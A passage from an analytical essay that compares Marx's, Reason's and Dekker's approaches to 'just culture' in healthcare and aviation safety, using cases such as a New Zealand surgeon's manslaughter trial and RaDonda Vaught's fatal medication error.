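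Marx's rule that the amount of harm should make no difference to punishment is meant for employers. He accepts that criminal courts punish a drunk driver more severely for killing someone than for damaging property. He also makes an exception for people who intend harm, because he thinks greater harm then deserves greater punishment.

### What managers ask

Marx's firm, Outcome Engenuity, turned his categories into a trademarked chart, the Just Culture Algorithm. The firm also sells the chart as software, and its *For Your Safety Culture* (2017) announced versions for single users and whole organisations. The full algorithm is licensed, so the publicly available sources are mostly training materials and hospital adaptations.

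The Nebraska slides begin with five questions for an investigation:

1. What took place, as the people involved tell it?
2. How do staff usually do this task?
3. What do the written rules call for?
4. What led to each error and each choice?
5. How was the organisation already controlling the risk?

Managers ask the second question of the person involved and of someone in a similar job. They look up the procedure only afterwards, presumably because a manager who has just read the rule will hear every answer as an excuse. Then they work backwards from the result and look for a cause behind each error and choice. In one exercise, a housekeeper waxes a floor at ten at night without putting out a warning sign, and the chief financial officer slips and badly injures his knee. The housekeeper thought he was alone, and the nearest sign was in another building. Staff often had to search for signs,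 and their manager knew this but chose not to buy more. Investigators also need to explain that choice, though under the slides' rules a failure to act is a cause only if the person already had a duty to act.

Managers then identify which duty each person breached. The algorithm distinguishes three:

- **The duty to avoid causing unjustifiable risk or harm.** A nurse finds two unlabelled syringes in her pocket and guesses from the volume which one she prepared. Marx's own slides, which NERC, the North American grid reliability body, has on its site, take this duty from the American negligence case *Palsgraf*.
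- **The duty to follow a procedural rule.** A hospital requires staff to use hand gel whenever they enter or leave a patient's room.
- **The duty to produce an outcome.** A records clerk has to be at work on time, and how he gets there is up to him.

In the hand gel exercise, a nurse sees a frail patient across the hall climbing out of bed and runs to catch her without stopping for the gel. Trainees then judge a second version in which the patient catches an infection from the nurse's hands and dies. The nurse made the same good choice both times. The clerk's case is harder to reconcile with Marx's principle. His employer has warned him that one more late arrival will lead to discipline, and then an accident closes the freeway while he is on it. Under the duty to produce an outcome, an employer judges him at least partly on results, an approach Marx rejects for errors in patient care.

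The slides call for three "voices" in the judgement. Leaders decide which rules apply and how much risk they will tolerate. The subjective standard covers what the person perceived, how they interpreted it and what they decided. The objective standard is Reason's substitution test, which Marx's followers kept but use alongside evidence of what the individual was thinking.

Marx's algorithm has a separate branch for repeated errors. In 2001 he traced them either to a job that makes mistakes likely or to something in the person's life, such as a recent trauma. He recommended retraining, help or a different task, none of them as punishment. The Nebraska example is a phlebotomist who has left tourniquets on six patients in two months. The tourniquets are the same light blue as the patients' gowns, the sleeves hide them, and the hospital dismissed her predecessor for the same error, though the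 laboratory director insists that the process isn't the problem.

In its version, UMMS asks whether the person's own choices are making the errors more likely. For repeated at-risk behaviour, it asks whether something in the system is responsible. If nothing is, a nursing course from the online provider Sophia advises managers to consider remedial action. This partly fills a gap in Reason's tree, where someone who commits a knowing violation never reaches the question about their history, even on the twentieth violation.

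### One nurse, two methods

A nurse is on a busy medication round. Her hospital requires her to check two identifiers before every dose, such as the patient's name and date of birth. She recognises a patient, greets him by name and, to save time, gives him his tablets without checking his date of birth.

She did not intend harm and had taken no drugs, but she knowingly broke a safe procedure. Reason's tree classifies this as a "possible reckless violation" if the procedure was workable and otherwise sound, or as a "system-induced violation" if she could not have finished the round on time while following it. Both categories are in Reason's grey area, and nobody has yet asked her whether she thought there was any danger.

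Marx would ask her. In the interview he describes a nearly identical case, in which nurses think they don't need two identifiers because they know who their patient is, and he classes it as at-risk behaviour. A manager should coach her and look at the length of the round. She would be reckless if she knew the ward had two patients with the same name, realised she might be giving the tablets to the wrong one, and carried on to get to her break.

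Marx and Reason differ in how much importance they give to the rule. CMPA's *Just culture*, guidance from a Canadian body that advises doctors, describes Reason's algorithm as rule-based. That is a little unfair to Reason, who excuses people when the rule is bad, but his algorithm does send anyone who knowingly breaks a good rule towards recklessness. Marx does not think a violation alone establishes culpability. He thinks some violations are right, and that hospitals have so many overlapping rules that staff will sometimes have to break one. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, a defence of Marx's model by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, says that most knowing violations are at-risk behaviour and that managers wrongly treat them as reckless.

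The middle category, risk-taking, is large. Marx reports that one American airline found a knowing violation of company policy in over half its maintenance mishaps, mostly because of habits that had developed without anyone realising how dangerous they were. Another found the same in over half its pilots' errors. Marx expects that if an airline punished all of these violations, staff would say they had followed the procedure. He describes trust in a reporting system as growing in stages, with people first reporting broken equipment, then their colleagues, then their own errors, and finally their own violations.

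Marx prescribes coaching for risk-taking, his middle category, whereas Reason's grey area has no fixed response. The nurse is still accountable for her choice. Unlike Reason, Marx doesn't wait for an accident or a serious incident, so a manager who sees her skip the check can coach her the same day.

### Who knows what the nurse was thinking?

The nurse's manager can establish that she skipped the check, but will find it harder to establish what she believed at the time. Once staff learn that "I thought it was safe" leads to coaching and "I knew it was risky" leads to a sanction, they all have a reason to give the first answer.

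Marx would reply that threatening to punish violations is worse. He suggests that if the phlebotomist had expected punishment, she might have told investigators that she followed the procedure and had no idea how the mislabelling happened. The hospital would then have learned nothing about labelling at the station. This is a good reason to accept a doubtful account when the stakes are small, but it doesn't help a panel decide whether to dismiss someone.

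His defenders therefore look for outward signs. Patient Safety Solutions asks how likely it is that anyone else in the organisation would have made the same choice. Its example is staff who turn down the volume of an alarm. Reviewers at first wanted to call this reckless, but then found that many people on the unit did it. ECRI adds that reckless people know their colleagues don't behave this way and usually act for their own benefit. These signs are useful but can mislead. If a whole ward knew that a shortcut was dangerous and took it anyway, none of them would be reckless on ECRI's description, because the shortcut is normal there.

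People who see the same events often disagree about the category. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* (2026), Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues showed short videos of safety incidents to 449 people in Spain, including clinicians, managers, journalists and members of patient associations. Participants classified each behaviour as honest error, at-risk or reckless. Their answers matched the researchers' classification in 48.4% of 2,610 judgements, compared with about a third expected from random guessing. The match rate was 67.4% for reckless behaviour, 48.3% for honest error and 46.0% for at-risk behaviour.

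The researchers deliberately chose incidents near the boundaries, so everyday cases may produce more agreement. Their classification was a consensus rather than an established standard, and participants couldn't question the people in the videos, though Marx's method requires this. Still, failing to check a patient's identity was among the acts that participants most often called reckless. The nurse in the example could be coached in one hospital and disciplined in another, depending on who judged her. Sidney Dekker, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, makes a related complaint that sorting acts into these categories leaves organisations with all the hard work of deciding what is just.

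### Is coaching a warning by another name?

A nurse may well feel that she is in trouble when her manager takes her aside to discuss a skipped check. In the Texas points scheme, coaching was the lowest step on a scale that ended in dismissal.

ECRI separates coaching from counselling. Coaching is a conversation to help someone see a risk and to find out why they took it. Managers should do it routinely, before anything goes wrong, and colleagues can coach each other. Counselling warns an employee, often in writing, that their job depends on changing their behaviour. ECRI rules out coaching that merely repeats the policy, because the nurse already knows it and needs to understand the danger.

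The distinction is clear enough in a first conversation but harder to maintain afterwards, because coaching changes what the nurse knows. If her manager explains on Tuesday how two patients with similar names came to be confused, she can't easily claim on Friday that she saw no risk, so a second violation looks more like recklessness. Marx accepts something like this, since he says that an organisation can't keep people who go on choosing to put patients in an unsafe place. If the manager keeps a record of the coaching, it starts to resemble a first warning. Without a record, the next manager may be unable to tell a nurse who never understood the risk from one who has heard about it five times.

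### The person who never thinks about risk

Marx's definitions seem to favour people who don't think about risk. A nurse who worries about the danger but skips a check anyway may face punishment, while one who has never thought about it gets coaching. In the UMMS toolkit, at-risk behaviour includes both making a wrong decision about risk and benefit and failing to make any such decision, so the second nurse is treated the same as someone who weighed the matter and got it wrong.

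Marx himself gives the best objection in the primer, quoting the official commentary on the Model Penal Code. People who know they may be punished for carelessness have another motive to think before they act. If so, punishing a careless person who was unaware of the risk could still make others more attentive.

Marx replies that the question is which policy makes the system safer, and that an organisation learns more when negligent people can come forward. He says that aviation and industrial injury programmes achieved "tremendous reductions" in adverse events by encouraging safe behaviour and protecting people who reported mistakes. But he gives no figures, and we can't tell from programmes that changed several things at once how much the leniency contributed. ECRI defends leniency on psychological grounds, arguing that experienced people stop noticing familiar dangers, so their failure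 to think about risk often comes from years of doing the job rather than from indifference.

In practice Marx doesn't always require a reckless person to be aware of the risk. His reckless driver thinks he is not choosing to harm the family in the next lane, and a drunk driver may sincerely believe that he can drive well. On the strict definition, that belief would make his behaviour at-risk rather than reckless. The Model Penal Code has a special rule that not noticing a risk is no defence if the person would have noticed it sober. The Nebraska slides go further, using a "reasonable person" standard to separate at-risk from reckless behaviour. A panel could use that standard to punish a nurse for missing a risk that any reasonable nurse would have seen, which is negligence, the category Marx removed.

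Marx has another answer for hospitals that don't want to wait for proof of what someone was thinking. They can teach staff why a step matters and then treat skipping it as reckless. Asked about the time-out, the pause in which a surgical team confirms that it has the right patient and the right operation, Marx said a hospital could do this only if it acted on every breach. Otherwise, he said, employees "will call their bluff".

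## Why does Dekker ask who draws the line?

A hospital that adopts Marx's categories still needs someone to decide which one a nurse's shortcut belongs in. Sidney Dekker, who has worked with airlines, hospitals and heavy industry, argues in *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (2008) that this decision matters more than the categories do, and that better definitions won't make it much easier. The paper criticises EUROCONTROL's definition of a just culture, although EUROCONTROL partly funded the work.

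### Culpability as a judgement made afterwards

Every proposal for a just culture includes a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and its supporters usually want the line to be clear. Dekker thinks people decide that an act was culpable after it has happened, and that their decision depends heavily on what they suppose the person chose and could control. He thinks supporters of a clear line wrongly assume that a careful investigator can find culpability in the act itself.

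Dekker takes the idea from the sociology of crime. Howard Becker argued in 1963 that deviance results from other people applying rules and sanctions to an "offender", and is not a quality of the act itself. Nils Christie pointed out that one person may call an unwanted act mad, another evil and a third a crime. A psychiatrist, a teacher, a priest and a judge would each ask something different about it and respond differently.

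Dekker then argues that each question in Reason's decision tree needs a further judgement before anyone can answer it. Reason asks whether the person intended the action and the harm. Hardly anyone in aviation or medicine intends harm, but prosecutors have still charged some people in these fields with manslaughter, and Dekker asks what exactly intent is, who has to prove it and with what expertise. Reason also asks whether the person knowingly violated a safe procedure. Dekker objects that "violated" already implies that the rule was right and the worker wrong, when staff constantly adapt written procedures because nobody who writes one can foresee every situation. Reason's question about training also depends on judgement, because training that looks deficient to one person may look normal for the industry, or better than normal, to another.

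The legal term negligence doesn't settle the matter either. Dekker quotes an aviation safety network's definition, which compares a person's conduct with the standard "required as normal in the community". He points out that before using it, a panel would have to decide what the normal standard is, how far below it the person fell, how much skill is reasonable, and whether the negligent act caused the harm.

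Dekker grants that Reason's questions may be a good start, and people answer questions like them all the time. But some person or group has to answer them, at a particular time and with interests of their own. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, the opening chapter of the third edition of his book *Just Culture*, he concludes that "there really is no line. There only are people who draw it."

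Dekker thinks fairness depends on who has the power to say what happened. A hospital's risk manager may fear a lawsuit, and a ward manager may have to answer to her own boss for problems on the ward. Either might find it convenient to conclude that one careless nurse was the whole cause. Dekker also argues that an organisation can agree in advance who will judge, and staff can rely on that agreement, but no amount of guidance will let them predict where the judges will draw the line.

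### The surgeon in New Zealand

Dekker's main example is a British heart and chest surgeon who moved to New Zealand. Three of his patients died during or just after operations, and the police charged him with manslaughter. A professional college had already found serious deficiencies in his work, and its report had reached the police. Dekker treats the charge as one of several ways to interpret the deaths, each with its own remedy.

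| Reading | What an investigator would ask | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Is the surgeon guilty of manslaughter? | Punishment |
| A move between countries | Do hospitals do enough to integrate doctors from abroad? | Better procedures for newcomers |
| Access to the profession | Who decides who may practise as a surgeon, and by what standard? | Tighter control of entry |
| Training | Does anyone test surgeons' skills regularly, as airlines test pilots every six months? | Education and regular checks |
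| Organisation | Why did the hospital have no quality control procedures, and only medical students to assist him? | Better management |
| Politics | Who decides how much money and oversight hospitals outside the capital receive? | Lobbying and elections |

Dekker doesn't name the surgeon, but the details match the case of Keith Ramstead. *Surgeon accused over deaths* (Kelsey, 1994) reported that the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons had judged seven of his operations "incompetently managed". Of his patients who had a lung removed, 23 per cent died, compared with an expected 6 to 9 per cent. Kelsey reported four manslaughter charges, but the jury gave verdicts on three deaths.

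At the surgeon's trial, according to *Judge's Private Discussion with Jury Foreman* (1999), a law journal's note on the case, the jury deliberated for 24 hours over three days and sent the judge two messages. One gave its verdicts, not guilty on two counts and guilty on the third. In the other, the jurors said that the surgeon had breached due care, skill and knowledge in all the cases, but that they could not establish those failures "as an essential cause". The judge discussed the verdicts with the foreman in private and told the lawyers about the second message only after the jury had gone. He then decided that the doubt about causation applied to the two acquittals and not necessarily to the conviction, and New Zealand's Court of Appeal agreed. In *Ramstead v The Queen*, in December 1998, the Privy Council in London held that his handling of the message was a material irregularity.

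This supports part of Dekker's argument. The jury found the same failure of care in all three deaths, yet only one was a crime under the law, and that conviction depended on how a judge read an ambiguous note. But the case also shows the argument's limits, because the surgeons' college and the jury asked different questions and both concluded that the care was poor. A death rate more than twice the expected one is also evidence against some readings of the case. If the hospital also failed to check his work, that doesn't excuse his own failure.

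Dekker might accept all this, since he says that no single reading is right and the others wrong. But he goes too far in concluding that there is no line. People can disagree about exactly when dusk ends without concluding that noon and midnight are the same. In the Spanish video study, Lorenzo and colleagues found that participants agreed most about recklessness and often cited the same factors in their explanations, such as the pressure people were under and whether they could have foreseen the risk.

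Dekker's own complaints also depend on some judgements being better than others. He warns against hindsight bias because it leads people to judge wrongly, and he wants staff who know the work on the panel because he thinks they will judge better than people who don't. It is easier to defend a more modest version of his argument, in which judges can be wrong about the facts and about the standard, and power helps decide whose mistakes go uncorrected. This version still makes the choice of judge important.

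### Who could draw it

Dekker doubts that courts see human performance any more accurately than other groups do, though they are the obvious candidate to draw the line because they have no stake in the outcome and have rules designed to keep them impartial. A 2003 European directive told states not to prosecute people for incidents they had reported, except in cases of gross negligence. But the state's own prosecutors and judges decide what gross negligence is, so a pilot considering whether to report an incident can't tell whether the directive protects him.

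He also thinks the threat of prosecution makes it harder to find out what happened. In 1999 a pipeline exploded near Bellingham, Washington, and killed three people. Federal prosecutors began a criminal inquiry while the National Transportation Safety Board was still investigating. Several of the pipeline operator's employees invoked their right not to incriminate themselves and refused to answer both the safety investigators and the police. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Palmerston North, New Zealand, killing four people, and its pilots faced manslaughter charges. When prosecutors won access to the cockpit voice recording, other pilots began switching off their recorders, until the country changed the law.

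A court and a colleague can judge the same act very differently. *Line Drawing* (Darby, 2012), a review of Dekker's book, retells the story of a Boeing 747 captain who almost hit an airport hotel on the approach to Heathrow. A court found him guilty of negligently endangering his aircraft and passengers and fined him £1,500, and his airline demoted him to first officer. A pilot friend asked him what the offence was. When the captain said it was endangering the passengers, the friend laughed and said that he did that every day he flew.

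After a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in 1996, killing 110 people, the editor of *Aviation Week* supported prosecuting the maintenance firm's staff, who had not put safety caps on oxygen generators that went into the hold. He thought workers needed some fear of prosecution. Dekker replies that such fear leads workers to report fewer errors, not to make fewer, and he cites a fall in reports after a prosecution of air traffic controllers. His reply works for a mechanic who forgets a cap, but less well for one who knows the cap is missing and signs for it anyway, because a threat may influence a deliberate choice. Courts and safety bodies also have different aims. *Regulation and criminal law enforcement in healthcare* explains that a regulator wants hospitals to learn, while prosecutors want to identify and punish offenders.

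Dekker considers three ways to soften the court's role, and finds a weakness in each.

- **A judge of instruction.** In some countries this official examines a prosecutor's case before it can go ahead, and can weigh the interests of the industry and the public. But the decision still belongs to a single legal official, and those wider interests count only if someone represents them fairly.
- **A prosecutor inside the regulator.** This prosecutor knows the industry and can notice details that an outsider would miss. But the regulator may have contributed to the accident, for instance by inspecting too little or by granting an exemption, and would then benefit from blaming a pilot. Dekker sees little protection against this except the regulator's self-restraint and perhaps an appeal to a higher court.
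- **A professional board.** Doctors, accountants and other professions discipline their own members, and courts seldom interfere. But the boards vary in quality, and a court must still decide when a case is serious enough for it to step in. Because they exist to protect the profession's integrity, they may also sacrifice a member to keep outsiders away.

When the employer draws the line, Dekker advises having a separate safety department handle incidents, so that the worker's own manager isn't necessarily the first to deal with him, and using colleagues' expertise in any decision that affects his standing. In the PSNet interview *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), he also asks for panels with members from different levels of the hierarchy. If the case concerns a surgeon, he would include an operating theatre nurse, who sees things the surgeon's peers don't.

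Dekker asks because a study of American hospitals by Terry von Thaden found, in Dekker's summary, that doctors typically consider the results of just culture procedures fair and nurses typically consider them unfair. He has also seen nurses use a reporting system to threaten a doctor who wouldn't do as they wanted. Broader panels therefore bring in more knowledge but also more quarrels. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* lists disagreement between professional groups about acceptable behaviour among the barriers to a just culture. Dekker's question also applies to the panels he proposes, because a manager who can't decide the case may still be able to choose who sits on the panel.

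### Fair rules, a fair hearing and repair

A fair decision depends on more than who makes it. In *'Just culture'*, Dekker and Breakey (2016) divide the subject into substantive, procedural and restorative justice. Substantive justice concerns whether the rules themselves are fair and legitimate. Procedural justice covers how an organisation establishes that someone broke a rule, what protection the accused has, and who decides. Restorative justice aims to heal the people and relationships that an incident has damaged.

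The case of the warehouse worker who props open the fire door could involve any of these kinds of injustice. A rule that nobody can follow while moving forty boxes is substantively unjust, however carefully the company applies it. If the manager who refused to replace the slow keypad also hears the disciplinary case, the procedure is unjust, even if the rule is good. A company could also have a fair rule and a fair hearing but leave the worker's colleagues wondering whether anyone cares that they were working beside an open fire door.

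The conditions for a fair hearing are old and fairly settled. In *Restorative Just Culture*, Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024) list an independent judge, a jury of peers and a way to appeal, and add that organisations follow these conditions unevenly. Meeting them would address much of Dekker's worry about power without requiring anyone to give up the line between blameless and culpable conduct. Reason asks for much the same things in his questions for managers. He and Dekker differ here mainly in emphasis, because Dekker thinks the questions Reason leaves to the end of his chapter should come first.

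### The restorative questions

Dekker proposes starting instead with different questions, including the three that open NHS England's 2025 tool. He calls the usual approach a retributive just culture, because it focuses on what punishment the person deserves, and contrasts it with a restorative one. The table combines material from his book and his short, public *Restorative Just Culture Checklist*.

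| | Retributive | Restorative |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which rule did someone break? Who did it? How bad was it, and what does the person deserve? Which manager or authority decides? | Who has been hurt? What do they need? Whose obligation is it to meet the need? What part does the community play in learning? |
| An "account" is | Something you settle or pay | Something you tell and learn from |
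| Accountability | Looks back, to find the person to blame and impose a proportionate sanction | Looks forward, to agree what needs doing and who should do it |
| Who takes part | The "offender" and the employer | Also victims, colleagues and the community |

Dekker's book describes sorting conduct into three categories, as Marx does, as "shades of retribution". That is not quite fair to Marx. Philosophers normally call a punishment retributive if its purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, and Marx wants sanctions only because they may deter. The label also makes retribution sound harsher than it is. Dekker's book says that retribution has limits and is not revenge, and *Improving responses to safety incidents*, a paper about the ideas of justice behind patient-safety policy, points out that the retributive principle reserves penalties for people who deserve them. Taken seriously,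 that principle would protect most of the people Dekker worries about.

The checklist itself is easiest to follow with a case, such as that of Marx's phlebotomist, whose mislabelled tube led to a transfusion reaction.

1. **Who is hurt?** The "first victim" is the patient. The "second victim" is the phlebotomist, since people who cause harm at work often suffer badly afterwards. Dekker also counts the hospital, whose reputation may suffer, and the community of people who saw the incident or felt its effects.
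2. **What do they need?** The patient needs to know what happened, some form of restitution, and reassurance that the hospital is preventing a repeat. The phlebotomist may need psychological support and a route back to her job. Her colleagues need to hear about the incident and its aftermath.
3. **Whose obligation is it to meet the need?** The phlebotomist has to tell the truth, express remorse and help others learn. The hospital has to offer help and look for causes in the system, such as bright lights that drive staff out of the room before they have labelled the tubes. Dekker expects the patient to tell their story and be willing to take part.
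4. **Are people ready to forgive?** Dekker describes this as a process of confession, remorse and then forgiveness, which takes time and may fail.
5. **Has the response met its four goals?** These are moral engagement, meaning that people have considered the right thing to do now; emotional healing; the practitioner's return to work; and organisational learning.

For each item, the user marks a point between "no" and "yes", and the marks together show what remains to be done. Marx would also have coached the phlebotomist and looked at the lighting. The biggest practical difference is that the patient is central here but has no role in Marx's algorithm.

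The colleagues' needs are easy to overlook as well. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe a Dutch air force pilot whose commanding officer had come to doubt his judgement. The commander listened to his side, was satisfied, and gave him no official warning. A retributive process would have ended there. Months later his colleagues were still gossiping about him, so the commander cancelled all flights and brought the squadron together. Only the pilot could repair things with the people who flew with him. He told them that he regretted betraying their trust and promised to do all he could to keep everyone on board safe, and they responded with compassion.

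### When someone should not go back to work

Dekker measures success partly by whether the practitioner returns to the job, and the checklist includes the question "If you fire someone, what have you fixed?" In the PSNet interview he describes the case of Kimberly Hiatt, a nurse in Seattle who gave a child an overdose of calcium chloride. The child died, although it later proved hard to connect the death to her error. The hospital fired her, and she lost her licence. She regained it only with humiliating conditions, and nobody wanted to hire her. Seven months later she killed herself.

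Her case supports mercy towards someone who made a single error, but it doesn't help a hospital decide what to do about a surgeon whose patients die too often. Dismissing such a surgeon would do some good, because he would stop operating there. Dekker agrees that some people are less fit for particular jobs than others, and the checklist allows for the parties to go separate ways. A hospital can also stop someone operating without deciding that he is to blame, just as it would if his eyesight failed. But somebody also has to decide whether to stop him, and the restorative questions contain no standard for that.

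Robert Wachter, the doctor who interviewed Dekker, pressed him on people who simply won't follow reasonable standards, such as a surgeon who doesn't believe in the checklist or a nurse who always "forgets" to clean her hands. Dekker said he would consider personal sanctions only when he was completely convinced that no reasonable system explanation remained. He worries that managers will put up a few washbasins, remind everyone of the rules and declare that they have done all they could. Wachter asked whether workers might too easily make excuses, such as not liking the colour of the soap. Dekker called that attitude nonsense, but he would rather ask how medical education produces it than punish the individual.

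Dekker is right about lazy managers, but his condition is nearly impossible to meet. An organisation could always improve something else, and while it looks for improvements, patients bear the risk from unwashed hands. A workable condition would require only that the organisation had done what was reasonable, but deciding that takes the kind of judgement he criticises.

### What victims are owed

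A different objection is that the restorative approach takes wrongdoing too lightly. Reis-Dennis (2018), in *What 'Just Culture' doesn't understand about just punishment*, imagines a doctor who leaves an operation she is supervising, at a crucial moment, to take a personal phone call. She gains an unfair advantage over colleagues who accept the rules, and her conduct implies that the rules are for other people. If the patient is harmed, she has caused an injury as well as an insult. He argues that punishment restores the equality she upset, but only if it expresses blame. Such punishment also respects her, he adds, because people resent responsible adults but only manage children, animals and machines.

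Reis-Dennis applies this argument to Marx's deterrence as well as to Dekker's forward-looking accountability, so he faults Marx for not being retributive at all. He limits the argument to clear cases of recklessness and malice and leaves room for excuses, so it doesn't apply to the phlebotomist. One of his criticisms fits Dekker's later work badly. He says that a forward-looking system gives the wrongdoer no outlet for guilt and no way to apologise or be forgiven, but the checklist has a place for all of these. He could still answer that the doctor with the phone call would have to do nothing about her advantage beyond apologising.

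Reis-Dennis admits that the safest hospital might well be one that fails to treat people as persons, in which case showing the respect he wants would lead to more deaths. He doesn't say how much safety a hospital should give up for that respect, which is the most important part of the question for an organisation whose purpose is care.

Robert Long, a social psychologist who advises companies on risk, worries about what restoration demands of victims. In *Is Restorative Justice a Panacea For Under Reporting?*, he cites research in which victims said they forgave an offender just to avoid the embarrassment of refusing, and he insists that refusing is a legitimate response to serious harm. The checklist is open to this criticism because it lists being "willing to participate" among the first victim's obligations, although Dekker does say that some victims will be unwilling or unable to forgive.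 An organisation could meet most of Long's concern by inviting victims to take part without expecting anything of them.

Victims don't all want the same thing, though. Dekker tells of parents who, after their baby died in a forceps delivery, asked what the hospital was doing to look after the obstetrician. He admits that it is hard to win the public over with such stories. Managers can't tell whether a particular family wants punishment or reconciliation without asking.

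### Whom restoration might suit

Dekker complains that the more power people have in an organisation, the fairer they find retributive systems. Long makes a similar complaint about restorative ones. He thinks that asking "what" went wrong instead of "who" is to blame is a play on words that lets executives avoid responsibility. The checklist gives his view some support, because it lists the organisation as an injured party alongside the patient, with its own need for "reputational repair".

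A case in Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues shows why it can matter who draws the line. A worker who prepared dangerous goods for air transport told his supervisor six times that a load was not properly packed or labelled, and the supervisor had it sent anyway. Inspectors happened to be at the destination, and the worker received fifteen fines of up to €1,500 each, which the authority later withdrew. Asking only what went wrong would do him little justice, because he needed someone to notice that the decision was not his. Dekker's question about whose obligation it is to meet each need can lead to the supervisor, but only if the people discussing the case are willing to name him.

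Leaders also decide whether a restorative process happens at all. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe Dutch military students who had put photographs of themselves and their teachers into Second World War images and shared them in a private chat group. The leaders, who saw only the final images, were horrified and immediately but wrongly concluded that the students were right-wing extremists. The jokes had grown gradually worse over months, and the students were studying the war in class at the time. They kept their places but still faced discipline. Leaders in hierarchical organisations also feel pressure to punish, because others see a firm response as strong leadership. So who draws the line still matters under a restorative approach, because the same few people choose whether to ask what someone deserves or what they need.

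Long would discard the vocabulary. He calls just culture a myth and a cult, complains that its supporters define neither justice nor culture properly, and says that the choice between retribution and restoration is a false one that ignores other ethical traditions. *Is Just Culture Unjust*, on the same website, treats just culture as an attempt to control people by reducing justice and culture to "behaviours". The complaint about definitions has some force, and Dekker told PSNet that a just culture is "more a catchy title" than something people can put into practice. But the complaint about a false choice fits the checklist better than the book, where Dekker says that the two approaches needn't exclude each other. Dropping the words also wouldn't remove the problem, because an airline that never used the phrase "just culture" would still have to decide what to do about the mechanic who left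 the bolt loose.

### Off the hook?

The most common suspicion about Dekker's approach is that it excuses people. He answers in a section heading in the third edition of his book, which states that neither retributive nor restorative justice "Lets People Off the Hook". In his 2008 paper, he argues that blaming people makes them less accountable, because they give fewer accounts of what they did and take less part in putting it right. In a restorative process, they have to tell the people they hurt what happened, say that they regret it and help to repair it. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, now teaches a version of this. Its workshop slides, *Retributive vs Restorative Just Culture*, describe staff as accountable for taking part in the healing, learning and improvement after an incident.

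This is plausible for a conscientious person. Facing an injured patient is probably harder than receiving a written warning, and Dekker argues that professionals already punish themselves more severely than their employers could. It is much less plausible for someone who feels no regret, because the process relies on a conscience that he doesn't have. He can recite an apology and return to work with little penalty.

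Malice and concealment are harder still. Long points out that asking only "what" and never "who" would have been a terrible way to investigate priests who abused children. Dekker does treat disclosure as a duty, and warns in the passages Darby quotes that not wanting to disclose can make a normal mistake look dishonest. But the checklist begins with the harm and has no step for finding out whether someone is lying about it. Its first step towards forgiveness is "telling the truth of what happened". A confession is worth little unless other people can check it, and the step also fits awkwardly with Dekker's view that a just culture accepts nobody's account as the true one.

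One European airline has a partial solution, described by Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues. After a puzzling flight, crews can go through a replay built from the aircraft's data and the accounts of the people involved. The data makes a false account harder to sustain. In return, the airline promises in advance not to open any other safety or disciplinary investigation once a crew has asked for a replay or accepted an invitation to one. That promise is easy to keep when a crew has misunderstood an instrument, but it would be very hard to keep if the replay showed that a pilot had deliberately endangered the aircraft. The airline could list exceptions beforehand, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular flight fell under one.

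## How would each method judge a nurse's fatal drug mix-up?

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught admits the mix-up, but people still disagree about how far she was to blame. The case is useful for comparing Reason's, Marx's and Dekker's approaches because so many people have already judged it.

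### The injection

Charlene Murphey, 75, entered the hospital on 24 December with a bleed in the brain. Two days later she went for a PET scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her, so a doctor ordered the sedative Versed (midazolam). The most detailed account of what followed is in CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), which sets the federal Medicare agency's inspection findings beside the hospital's replies.

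A pharmacist approved the order at 2:49 pm. Vaught went to an electronic drug cabinet and typed "VE", but no Versed appeared, because the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names. She then used the override, which lets nurses take a drug urgently before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. She typed "VE" again and chose the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The cabinet recorded the withdrawal at 2:59.

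A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders, and the vial's red cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium is a powder, while Versed is a liquid (Michigan Public, 2022). Vaught looked at the back of the vial for mixing directions but didn't re-check the name. According to The Vanderbilt Hustler (2022), the university's student newspaper, state investigators found that she ignored or overrode five warnings. She told them she had been distracted because she was training a new nurse.

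Vaught gave the injection and left. Staff called the emergency team at 3:29, half an hour after she took the drug from the cabinet. They restarted Murphey's heart, but her brain was badly damaged, and she died at 1:07 the next morning after doctors withdrew life support.

Before then, a colleague had shown Vaught the vial and told her it wasn't Versed. Vaught told the inspectors that she went straight back to Murphey's room and told the medical team that she had given vecuronium and that it was her mistake. She also reported the error in the hospital's incident system, according to the timeline in Human Factors 101's *Is human error a crime?* (2022).

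### The judgements that followed

Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught on 3 January 2018 for not following the "five rights" of giving medicine: the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. That month it also reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the error publicly. Both events appear in a timeline from UT Law CLE, a training programme for lawyers.

The hospital didn't report the error to state or federal regulators, as the law required, and told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of natural causes, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. Regulators learned of the error from an anonymous tip in October 2018.

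The state health department at first closed Vaught's case without action. Prosecutors charged her in February 2019 with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. The department then reversed its decision, and the nursing board revoked her licence. On 25 March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide (Churcher, 2022) but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offence, and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

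Vaught faced up to eight years in prison. On 13 May 2022 she received three years' supervised probation, with a chance to clear her record afterwards, according to *RaDonda Vaught gets 3 years probation for fatal medication error* (Becker's Hospital Review). *RaDonda Vaught Receives Probation* (Working Nurse) reported that the judge considered what Vaught had already lost and found that she had "credibly expressed remorse".

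Vanderbilt received no punishment. CMS threatened to end the hospital's Medicare contract but accepted a corrective plan in November 2018. A state agent testified that the health department thought the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", although she had investigated only Vaught.

The case illustrates well Dekker's argument that the verdict depends on who gives it. The health department judged the same injection twice, before and after a criminal charge, and reached opposite conclusions.

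### The decision tree, one act at a time

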